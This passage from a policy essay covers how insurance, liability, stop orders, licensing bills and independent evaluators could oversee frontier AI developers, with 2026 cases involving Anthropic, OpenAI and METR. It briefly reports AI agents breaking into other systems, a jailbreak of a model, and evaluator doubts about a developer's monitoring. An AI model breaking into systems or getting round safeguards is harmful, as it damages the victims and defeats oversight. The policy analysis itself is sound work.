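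Compulsory insurance is one of Shavell's remedies for the judgment-proof problem, but it helps only up to the limit of the policy. A $2 billion policy would cover a thousandth of the damage from a disaster that cost $2 trillion, and the insurer would have no financial reason to care about the rest.

Trout (2024) proposes a compulsory disaster programme for developers whose models exceed a threshold of computing power. They would pay a risk-priced fee for every training run, based on "effective compute", which is roughly the computing power used, adjusted for better algorithms. This fee would be easy to calculate, but if it depended on computing alone, a careful developer would pay as much as a careless one with a model of the same size. It would discourage large training runs without rewarding safeguards, unless an evaluator's findings could lower it.

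Developers could also insure one another. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a plan to make them share liability for each other's catastrophes, which might lead them to set up a mutual insurance company, as many large American law firms have done. Each developer would then have a financial reason to monitor its rivals' safety. Developers would be unlikely to let competitors read their internal records, so the mutual would probably hire outside evaluators and become another kind of common fund.

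Private insurers are reluctant to take on these risks. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked regulators for permission to limit what they pay for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. Another insurer, Mosaic, considered the technology too much of a "black box". A law requiring insurance that nobody would sell would amount to a ban on developing frontier models, so legislators would need to provide public cover or set the required amount low enough for insurers to offer it.

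CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* attributes the retreat to information asymmetry, since insurers can't see which models their customers run or whether the safeguards those customers describe exist. The analysis is about businesses that use AI, but an insurer would face the same difficulty with developers. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and even then insurers never built the means to verify their customers' security and make them improve it. An AI insurer would need evaluators with deep access from the start, but a developer that can choose among insurers might prefer one that asks for less. A law requiring insurance would therefore also have to set the minimum access that every insurer's evaluators must get.

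## Attaching legal consequences to findings

An outside evaluator that learns a model is dangerous can only tell people, unless a law or a contract gives its finding some further effect, whereas an insurer can raise the developer's premium. Miranda Bogen, who once led responsible-AI strategy at Meta, directs the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), an advocacy group. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) quotes her as saying that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools".

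Contracts can attach some consequences to an evaluator's findings. A hospital chain could reserve the right to cancel its purchase of an AI system if an evaluator reports a serious flaw, and a developer could promise an evaluator that it will fix any flaws the evaluator finds. But contracts mostly protect the people who sign them. If the developer and the evaluator let that promise lapse, a member of the public whom the model might harm usually can't enforce it, so a law is generally needed to give findings about public dangers legal force.

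### From publication to a stop order

A finding can have seven kinds of effect, which the table lists roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Effect | What happens after a bad finding | How the model might still do harm |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | Customers, journalists and legislators learn of the problem | The developer waits for attention to fade |
| Report to the board | Directors learn of it and can overrule managers | The directors accept the risk |
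| Report to government | Officials learn of it and can investigate | No official has the power or the will to act |
| Advantage in court | Victims can use the finding as evidence of carelessness | The developer releases the model and pays later, if it can |
| Required correction | The developer must fix the flaw or face a penalty | The repair is weak, or the penalty costs less than the repair |
| Refusal of a licence | The developer may not release the model | The developer uses it internally, if the licence covers only release |
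| Stop order | The developer must suspend training, use or release | The order comes too late, or the developer defies it |

The order is only approximate, since a board that can dismiss the chief executive may achieve more than a regulator that can impose only a small fine. The biggest change comes with required corrections, because the law then limits what the developer may do. Before that point, a developer can disagree with a finding and release the model anyway, although a court may later hold it liable.

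A duty to report to government works better if it binds the evaluator as well as the developer. Otherwise, an evaluator with a confidentiality agreement may have to choose between breaking its contract and keeping quiet about a release it considers dangerous. Anthropic's draft bill would have required evaluators to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours about an imminent risk of the kinds the bill listed, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

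Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced a bill on 10 November that would have the NSA examine new models for abilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. A developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Gottheimer thinks outside testers can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review.

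Licensing requirements and stop orders can both keep a model off the market, but they lead to different outcomes when the evidence is inconclusive. A developer that needs a licence must wait for the regulator's approval, so inconclusive evidence keeps the model off the market. Under a stop-order law, the model can stay in use until the government has enough evidence to prohibit it. A licensing system will therefore tend to delay more safe models and allow fewer dangerous ones than a stop-order system.

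The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July, would let the Department of Homeland Security, after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials, order a company to slow or shut down an AI system. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports penalties of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. A company with annual sales of $20 billion takes in about $55 million a day, so the higher penalty would exceed a third of its daily revenue.

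Even a severe penalty has no effect if the law doesn't cover the event. Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, but the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". The break-in began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. The bill also covers a system only if its operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A new system would have no revenue from the previous year, so the bill might not cover it unless the department treated it as a version of an older one.

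### The September accord

President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement to adopt four layers of controls, in addition to any other precautions. Each company is to monitor its models with internal controls, have an internal team check that the controls work, bring in an independent external auditor, and set up an independent committee to oversee the teams doing the checking. Trump called the pact "morally binding", according to MyJoyOnline's *Trump unveils 'Super Intelligence Force' to oversee AI policy*.

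Five days later, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its job is to coordinate federal AI policy, and it reports to the president and his chief of staff.

On 3 December, administration officials met Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Nvidia to set dates. By 31 December, each company is to hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls that monitor its models. Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), which quotes the White House statement, gives 31 January 2027 as the date for minimum standards for internal controls. The independent committee is to meet by the same day to assess whether the company is keeping to the accord, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026).

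The December deadline rests on the companies' own pledge. iDNES.cz and Sputnik both describe it as a commitment the companies made under the accord, and neither mentions a statute or executive order behind it. A company that has no auditor on 1 January will therefore have broken a promise to the president, but that alone will not break a law. Transformer's newsletter reported that the Force had "set" the deadline, which could give the impression that a regulator had issued an order.

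Breaking a public promise can have legal consequences. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and it has done so when companies broke their published privacy promises. But the commission would have to show that the broken promise misled consumers about something that mattered to them, and it usually can't fine a company for a first deception.

On the scale of consequences, the accord is closest to a report to the board. Scott Kupor, the Force's vice chair, has suggested that auditors could report to corporate boards while officials verify compliance and pursue enforcement. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reports that he pointed to existing laws on product liability and corporate responsibility as part of the answer. Those laws let victims sue after a model harms them, but they give the auditor's finding no special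 force before then.

The published terms also omit what a company must do if its auditor finds that a model is dangerous. A company could hire an auditor on 30 December, receive an alarming report in March, put it before the committee and release the model in April without breaking any of the reported commitments. The effect of such a report will depend largely on who sits on these committees and whether they can publish a disagreement with management. Anthropic and OpenAI had already let in embedded evaluators before the December meeting, so if those evaluators count as auditors, the deadline mainly affects the other four companies.

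### Three bills in Congress

Three federal proposals would give findings much more force. Representative Lori Trahan published a summary of her revised FRONTIER Act on 19 November. Representative Don Beyer's office released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December, and Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act the next day. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a similar structure in all three. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up a system of evaluations, the government could block dangerous models, and states could keep their own stronger laws.

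| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations (IVOs) | IVOs | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Who decides | The developer, unless the government blocks the model | The government, which must approve an advanced model before release | The Commerce Secretary can block release |
| What triggers action | An "imminent catastrophic risk", in the July version | A plan to release an advanced model | Failure to meet federal safety standards, unacceptable danger, or an emergency |
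| Liability | No new liability rule reported | No new liability rule reported | Developers answer for unintended actions their models take against third parties |
| Starting date | Not reported | Not reported | Emergency powers almost at once, most other measures after 18 months |

The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. It has no binding federal safety standards, so it relies heavily on private organisations to judge whether a developer has dealt with its risks adequately. Fathom, the nonprofit that promotes IVOs, considers this a strength because testers can improve their methods without waiting for Congress to amend a statute. But two competent testers may disagree about what is adequate, and a developer could then hire the more lenient one unless the government's power to revoke licences deters this.

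The bill defines catastrophic risk more precisely. Its July text, *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), uses the same thresholds for deaths, injuries and damage as California's SB 53. But the Commerce Secretary would have had to find that such a risk was imminent before suspending a company's work. A model that could teach people to make a virus might cause no deaths for a year, so a court could doubt that the risk was imminent. Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that the July version let developers decide whether to release dangerous models, and expected the market for private audits to take years to set up.

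Under the MONITOR Act, the developer of an advanced model would need approval before releasing it, so nobody would have to prove that disaster was close. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Private organisations would still do the testing, so a regulator that couldn't check their work would be approving models on trust.

The SAFE AI Act would change the most. Government evaluators would test models before internal use as well as before release, so the tests would cover internal prototypes like the main one behind the Hugging Face break-in. CAISI could also require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep meaningful human oversight of AI development. Hashim and colleagues conclude that the Act could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

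The draft's liability rule would also help victims directly by letting them recover damages, while the bill's civil penalty would go to the government. A developer would be liable if its agents broke into another company's systems on their own initiative, even if it had never intended the attack. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), reviewing an earlier blueprint for federal rules, argued that liability for severe harms would attach consequences to the blueprint's other duties. That holds for harms a company can afford to pay for, but the judgment-proof problem remains for larger ones.

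Putting government evaluators inside the companies would take far more staff than CAISI has. The institute warned that a requirement to test before release can be enforced only as far as CAISI has the capacity to test. Ten evaluators at each of five developers, at $500,000 a person, would cost $25 million a year, two and a half times CAISI's 2026 appropriation. That is a small sum for the federal government, so the difficulty would be finding fifty suitable people. The institute also noted that with only about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than building a private testing industry from scratch.

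Timing is a more serious weakness of the SAFE AI Act. If the president signed it in January 2027, most of its measures would start in July 2028. Until then, the Commerce Secretary would have emergency power to halt a model but would lack most of the testing system meant to show when to use it. Congress could shorten this gap by starting the duty to give evaluators access at the same time as the emergency power, and leaving the standards, which take longer to write, for later.

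None of the three is close to becoming law. Only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican backer. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who co-led the original FRONTIER Act, has not joined the revised one. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, count at least 259 Democrats in the next House and 56 in the Senate. The Senate total is four short of the 60 votes most bills need to get past a filibuster, and the president could veto any bill that passed.

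### What false alarms cost

How well a power to block models works depends on how accurate the tests are. To use invented figures, suppose developers submit 100 models, of which 5 are dangerous. A test catches 80 percent of the dangerous models but wrongly flags 10 percent of the safe ones.

| | Dangerous | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4 | 9.5 | 13.5 |
| Passed | 1 | 85.5 | 86.5 |
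| Total | 5 | 95 | 100 |

Of the 13.5 flagged models, only 4, or about 30 percent, are dangerous. The test is still informative, because a flagged model is six times as likely to be dangerous as one picked at random. But if a regulator blocks every flagged model, about seven in ten of those it blocks will be safe, because safe models far outnumber dangerous ones.

Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Let *H* be the average harm the regulator averts by blocking a dangerous model, and *C* the loss from blocking a safe one, including lost profits and forgone benefits to users. Blocking all the flagged models averts *4H* of harm and causes *9.5C* of losses, so it is worthwhile only if *H* is more than about 2.4 times *C*. If blocking a dangerous model also sacrifices benefits worth *C*, the total loss is *13.5C*, and *H* must be more than about 3.4 times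 *C*.

Even a potential catastrophe may not meet that threshold. If a dangerous model has a 10 percent chance of causing $1 billion in damage, *H* is $100 million. If blocking a safe model also costs $100 million, blocking every model the test flags averts $400 million in expected harm at a cost of $950 million. If the potential damage were $20 billion, *H* would be $2 billion, and blocking them all would avert $8 billion in expected harm at the same cost, easily justifying it.

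The answer also depends on how common dangerous models are. If only 1 in 100 were dangerous, the test would flag 0.8 dangerous models and 9.9 safe ones, and *H* would have to exceed about 12 times *C*. If 20 in 100 were dangerous, *H* would only have to exceed half of *C*. Nobody knows the true share, and it may rise as models become more capable, so a rule that blocks too much today could be too lenient in two years.

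### Second tests, deadlines and appeals

A second test can remove most of the false alarms. Suppose another evaluator retests the 13.5 flagged models with a different, equally accurate method whose errors are independent of the first method's. The second test flags 3.2 of the 4 dangerous models and 0.95 of the 9.5 safe ones. If the regulator blocks only the models that fail both tests, more than three-quarters of the blocked models are dangerous, and blocking them is worthwhile as long as *H* exceeds about 0.3 times *C*.

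When *H* and *C* are both $100 million, blocking after one test loses $550 million overall. Blocking after two tests gains $225 million, and the extra tests would cost only about $68 million even at $5 million each. But if the second evaluator uses the same questions as the first, it will repeat many of the same mistakes, and most of this benefit will disappear.

The second test also clears an average of 0.8 dangerous models that the first one caught. If *H* is more than about 11 times *C*, that loss outweighs the savings, and the regulator should block a model after a single failure. For the worst dangers, a developer should therefore have to explain the failed test or repair the model instead of just taking another test. The risk grows with each attempt allowed, and a dangerous model, which has a 20 percent chance of passing each test, has a 67 percent chance of passing at least one of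 five independent tests.

The regulator can temporarily hold the model back while the second test runs. If a month's delay costs $10 million per model, holding the 9.5 safe models for a month costs $95 million, a tenth of the cost of blocking them. After ten months, holding them costs as much as blocking them, so a temporary hold needs a deadline.

The law must settle what happens if the government misses its review deadline. Gottheimer's bill gives the NSA 30 days, extendable by another 30, and lets the developer release the model if the agency hasn't finished. This protects companies from a slow or hostile agency, but an understaffed agency will let dangerous models through. If the law instead barred release until the review was finished, officials could block any model by doing nothing. A reasonable compromise would start the review period only when the developer has handed over everything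 the agency needs, and let the agency extend the hold only by showing a judge specific evidence of danger.

In the example, 70 percent of developers whose models failed the first test would have a good case on appeal, so appeals matter for accuracy as well as fairness. A developer may know that its model succeeded at a biology task only because the tester accidentally left the answer in a file. The developer needs to see enough of the evidence to point this out. If the evidence is secret, an independent expert with a security clearance could examine it on the developer's behalf.

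A block should normally stay in force during the appeal, since a developer can't recall a model once people have downloaded it. The appeal therefore has to be quick. In emergencies, American judges can already issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, and the order normally expires within 14 days unless the judge extends it. A stop-order law could let officials halt a model for a similar period on their own authority and require a judge's approval to extend the halt.

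A regulator can also match the consequence to the strength of the evidence. One failed test might justify a report to the government and a short hold, while a second failure with a different method might justify a required correction. The regulator could save a long block for models whose developers can't or won't fix the flaw. A correction that works is much less burdensome than a block, so corrections are worth requiring on weaker evidence.

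### Political misuse

A president with the power to stop AI models could use it, or threaten to use it, against a critic's model. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors promise due process and describe its emergency power as limited to models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). These protections would restrain an administration only if a judge could ask for its evidence of the danger.

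Anthropic's draft went furthest in this direction by leaving the decision to a federal judge. Hashim objected that this arguably made it legally harder to prevent the release of a dangerous model than it is today. Preventing abuse by officials conflicts with blocking dangerous models quickly, because a rule that slows a vindictive official also slows a conscientious one. Letting officials act alone for two weeks limits the damage from both abuse and delay.

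Politics could still influence these decisions without a stop-order power. In June, the Commerce Department used export controls to block Anthropic's models without any law written for that purpose. A statute that required written reasons, a stated threshold and a judge's involvement could leave officials with less discretion than they have now, but only if they could not use export controls instead.

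Officials can also abuse their power by doing nothing. If an evaluator reports that a politically favoured company's model is dangerous and the Commerce Secretary ignores the report, there is no order to appeal. A law could require the secretary to answer such reports in writing within a fixed time and send copies to the relevant committees of Congress. State laws would provide another check, as long as Congress leaves the stronger ones in place.

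### Slower innovation and concentrated power

Kupor has warned that slowing American development would not stop other countries from advancing. This is a strong argument against a long pause, but a weaker one against blocking a particular model that would help attackers shut down American hospitals. That model would threaten the hospitals whatever other countries were building. If a foreign developer is six months behind, a block gives the hospitals up to six months to repair their systems. Amodei, who supports a government power to block unsafe models, accepts part of Kupor's argument. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes him rejecting a pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

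How much a law hinders innovation also depends on how many companies it covers. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that the FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would put its lightest requirements on companies that only use AI tools built by others. The AI Kill Switch Act would cover a system only if training it cost more than $100 million in computing. Such thresholds spare most start-ups, but as training costs fall, dangerous models may increasingly fall below them.

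A paper that Bogen co-wrote for CDT in September warned of capture and of "regulatory moats", rules that protect established companies from newcomers. It also noted that industry proposals mostly target catastrophic risks, so they may miss harms to civil rights and liberties. Even a fair licensing test can create a moat if a newcomer waits six months for its first approval while an established developer gets routine approvals in one month.

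Licensing companies instead of models would give the government much more power, because it could stop a company from operating at all rather than refuse one model at a time. Representative Pramila Jayapal's framework for a National AI Charter Act would require any AI company worth at least $1 billion to get Congress's approval to operate, and to renew its charter every ten years. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes the framework as aiming to break up private power by barring any company from owning both AI systems and the infrastructure they run on. But a company whose whole business depends on a vote in Congress has reason to please its members in everything it does.

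Dividing the work also limits how much power any one office gains. Under the FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts, private organisations would test models and the government would decide whether to block them, so an official who wanted a particular result would need the tester's cooperation or have to act against its report. The SAFE AI Act would put standards, testing and blocking under the Commerce Department. Its evaluators would not depend on developers' fees, but they would work for the official whose decision is based on their findings. Congress could reduce the risk of pressure from that official by protecting evaluators from dismissal and giving them the right to publish a dissent, with the dangerous details removed.

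## Three cases from 2026, from evidence to decision

In June 2026 the US government forced two frontier models off the market without any of the stop-order laws that Congress is now considering. It already had the authority it needed, and it made little use of its own testers. That autumn, METR had a great deal of information from its work at Anthropic but no authority to order anything. In Australia, an AI agent broke into a government website, and the government learned of it only when OpenAI told it twelve weeks later.

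### Mythos and Fable

By early June, at least three parties had information about the capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic had its own test results. CAISI seems to have run tests days before the models went offline, and its director, Chris Fall, reportedly received a technical briefing, according to Transformer. A researcher at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that might let people use Fable 5 for cyberattacks. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, reports that a warning about it reached officials through Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy.

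The Commerce Department could act on the warning because it runs the export-control system. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed an "is-informed" letter, which tells a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* explains that Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access to either model. The company had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

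The letter cited a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies, and a rule on exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Commerce had never treated access to a model as an export, and export controls were poorly suited to the reported danger because a jailbreak helps attackers of any nationality. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 while a foreign engineer at Anthropic waited for a licence to work on the repair.

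Nobody has published the letter, and the reason for it remains in dispute. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that Anthropic called the episode a narrow misunderstanding and said that other models on the market behaved the same way. A security researcher who had seen the underlying work described it as defensive research and rejected the word "jailbreak". Another explanation is that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy it. That account has a single source, and Anthropic says nobody raised the matter with it. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) quotes an unnamed senior official who gave Fox Business a different reason, blaming the company's handling of the vulnerabilities for damaging the government's trust.

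These explanations call for different evidence. Testers can make the same requests of several models to find out whether Fable 5 gave attackers more help than models already on sale. Finding out who had used Mythos is a job for Anthropic's security staff and the intelligence agencies. No test of a model can settle whether its developer behaved recklessly. Outsiders can't tell whether CAISI's results should have mattered much unless they know which concern led to the order.

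The people who decided were mostly not technical. Transformer, relying partly on unnamed sources and on Politico's reporting, describes a struggle for influence among people with access to the president. They included his chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Sacks and several business leaders. Lutnick, whose department formally made the decision, apparently had less influence.

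They had different reasons to act. The Wall Street Journal story in Hindustan Times, also based on unnamed sources, reports that Bessent and Cairncross wanted to give security more weight in evaluating models, while Sacks warned that overzealous testing could slow innovation. These positions were not fixed, since Bessent and Wiles later pressed the Commerce Department to help Anthropic restore access. Fall did not hold technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials until the Monday after the White House had first responded.

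The department lifted the restrictions in two steps. On 26 June, Lutnick decided that Anthropic had adequate safeguards for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5, and the company reopened it to American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, but Fable 5 stayed blocked. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that the department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June after a review of the security concerns. The episode had lasted 18 days. None of these accounts mentions a published technical finding as the basis for either imposing or lifting the restrictions.

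A duty to consult CAISI might have changed that. A law could let Commerce suspend a model immediately but give CAISI a week to answer two questions: whether the reported flaw works, and whether it gives attackers more help than they can already get elsewhere. If CAISI answered no to the second question, Commerce would have to lift the order or state another reason for it.

Such a duty would have let Congress or a court see whether the government was responding to a dangerous model or to a company it distrusted. It might not have changed the decision, because CAISI's findings on the two models, which are secret, may have supported the block.

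The episode fits poorly into the division between governments, evaluators and developers. Within the government, testers, trade officials and the president's advisers had different information and goals. The warning that prompted the government to act came from Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic, sells access to its models and builds rival ones. Amazon had good reason to test Fable 5 and several possible motives for reporting what it found. A system that accepts evidence only from accredited evaluators would have missed this warning, but one that acts on any rival's complaint would invite abuse. Having a neutral office quickly repeat the test is a reasonable way to deal with both problems.

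### GPT-5.6

Two weeks after the order to Anthropic, the government got much of what it wanted from OpenAI by asking. On 26 June OpenAI postponed the full launch of GPT-5.6 and limited access to a small group of partners, whose details it shared with the authorities, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*. The company had shown officials what the models could do and how it planned to release them.

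OpenAI also had a lot of its own evidence. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 rollout delayed amid US national security review* (2026), a Tech Portal article relaying a report by The Information, says that the company used more than 700,000 hours of processor time on testing and brought in outside experts. OpenAI concluded that the model stayed below the company's highest risk level for hacking. The White House offices that Cairncross and Kratsios run asked OpenAI to hold the model back. According to Transformer, CAISI was again only peripherally involved.

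No statute let either office hold back a model, and the executive order of 2 June is voluntary, so OpenAI could have refused. But it had just watched Anthropic lose two models to an export-control letter. Both companies had also confidentially filed to sell shares to the public, which gave them more to lose in a fight with the government. Because OpenAI complied with a request, there was no order it could appeal.

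How far the government controlled the release is less certain. *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026), again citing The Information, reports that Altman told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer". OpenAI's public statement mentioned only that it had shared the partners' details. Altman wrote on X that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but that he disliked having the government pick the customers, which suggests that what he reportedly told staff is right.

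OpenAI had agreed to the limits temporarily while it worked with officials on what it called a "repeatable process", and the administration later approved a wider release. Until then, a hospital that wanted to use GPT-5.6 to find flaws in its own software could not know whether it qualified or how long it would wait. Published criteria for trusted partners, which the Federation of American Scientists wants, would have helped. So would a date on which the restriction would lapse unless officials gave a reason to extend it.

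Hoefer had warned in mid-June that individual enforcement decisions can accumulate into something like a rule before anyone has debated it. GPT-5.6 is a fairly clear example. The letter to Anthropic did not apply to OpenAI, but after reading about it, OpenAI knew what the government might do.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

In a May review, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of staff who used its model, and METR thought the sample, questions and framing made the results weak evidence about overall risk. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI might speed up research before it could fully automate it.

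In October METR reviewed a different part of Anthropic's next risk report, published in August. This part dealt with misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. METR's best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, as Anthropic had said. But it attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than to safeguards or alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

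If a model is safe mainly because it can't do very much, how long that reason holds depends on how fast models improve. METR was already measuring that speed. From 12 August to 29 October, it examined internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about fifteen staff, which took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

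METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. The main measurement used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. A speed of 1.9 on this index means that a year of work brought as much improvement as 1.9 years at the old rate.

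| Measure | Speed compared with the earlier rate | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, plausibly 1.3 to 3 | It rests partly on evidence that readers cannot see |
| The index, Anthropic's models only | 1.9 times, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 | The tasks are easy to check, and progress on them may exceed progress elsewhere |
| The same index, analysed in other ways | 1.1 to 2.9 times | The answer depends on choices that reasonable analysts make differently |
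| The index, all developers' models included | 1.4 times | METR has two explanations for the lower figure and has not settled on one |
| Anthropic's published figure for its Haiku 5.5 model | 1.7 times | It leaves out newer, unreleased models |
| Informal polls of Anthropic's staff | Up to 12 times | These were quick guesses about individual work, which METR considered very weak evidence |

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current speed-up, though METR stressed how uncertain this was. METR was more confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up. It also saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in this finding because its understanding of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the work.

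Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected much acceleration, which makes it less likely that they were looking for an alarming result.

### The missing evidence

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on the removed information. Anthropic took out most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including its analysis of the obstacles to further progress. METR then published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

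Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining exactly what drove the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and give rivals "a roadmap", which would worsen the risks that worried METR.

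That argument does not apply to a government specialist bound to secrecy, or to another evaluator working on Anthropic's premises. A second reader would be especially valuable here because METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to read it.

The gap between public and private versions had already mattered in August. Anthropic's safety policy includes an early warning threshold for AI that greatly speeds up research. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public version of the August report described research as significantly faster "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to the private version, the central estimate was just below two and was more likely too high than too low, but the true factor might plausibly exceed two. METR used figures in the private version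 to calculate that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

Anthropic's public statement was defensible as a best estimate, but it left out the uncertainty that readers most needed to know about. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed the warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's judgement that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

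A rule based on a single number will keep producing this dispute. With a threshold of two and the index's estimate of 1.9 (range 1.5 to 2.8), Anthropic has not crossed the threshold if the rule uses the best estimate. If the rule applies whenever a crossing can't be ruled out, Anthropic has to act as though it has crossed. If the company may wait until it is nearly certain, it can continue until the bottom of the range passes two, when the best estimate might be well above that. An early warning is meant to come before anyone is sure, so it should follow the second rule, even though this will cause some false alarms.

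### Who could act on METR's findings

Only Anthropic had to act on them, and only because of a policy that it wrote and can change. Its incentives were mixed. Rapid progress could appeal to investors in a company about to sell shares, and it supported Amodei's argument for slowing the industry down, but admitting that the company had crossed its own warning line was less comfortable.

On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected of future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. The policy allows either basis, so Anthropic could say it had met the threshold without conceding that it had been wrong in August. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, writing that, from her reading of the evidence and the policy, Anthropic seemed to have crossed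 the threshold already.

METR's report may have prompted the statement, but the timing doesn't prove it, because McCandlish had promised on 5 November that Anthropic would explain within weeks where it stood against its policy. The choice of document also suggests another motive. American law makes companies liable for misleading investors in such filings, so Anthropic, which was preparing to list its shares, had a legal reason to be candid that was separate from AI law. Investors and securities regulators are usually left out of accounts of AI oversight, but for a few weeks they may have influenced what Anthropic disclosed more than any AI office did.

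Narrower redactions would have made METR's findings more useful. That has partly changed, since Reuters reported that the October terms for METR's embedded team allow Anthropic only narrow redactions, though McCandlish described the acceleration study as separate from that programme. Under the newer terms, METR could at least have contested the larger cuts.

The other change would be to get the full report to a public body that could understand it and respond. Mowshowitz endorses a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would need no new law. A subpoena would get the documents to people with authority, but few members of Congress could judge whether METR had read the evidence correctly. CAISI's specialists probably could, so a committee that obtained the report would do well to ask for their help.

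Although METR was an outside evaluator, it also relied on expertise inside Anthropic. Two Anthropic researchers spent substantial time collecting data, running analyses and commenting on the work, and METR believed that nobody knew more than they did about measuring the acceleration at Anthropic. Their help probably improved the study, but it also meant that METR's understanding of the data depended largely on people at the company it was assessing, which is another reason to want a second reader.

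### The Medicare portal

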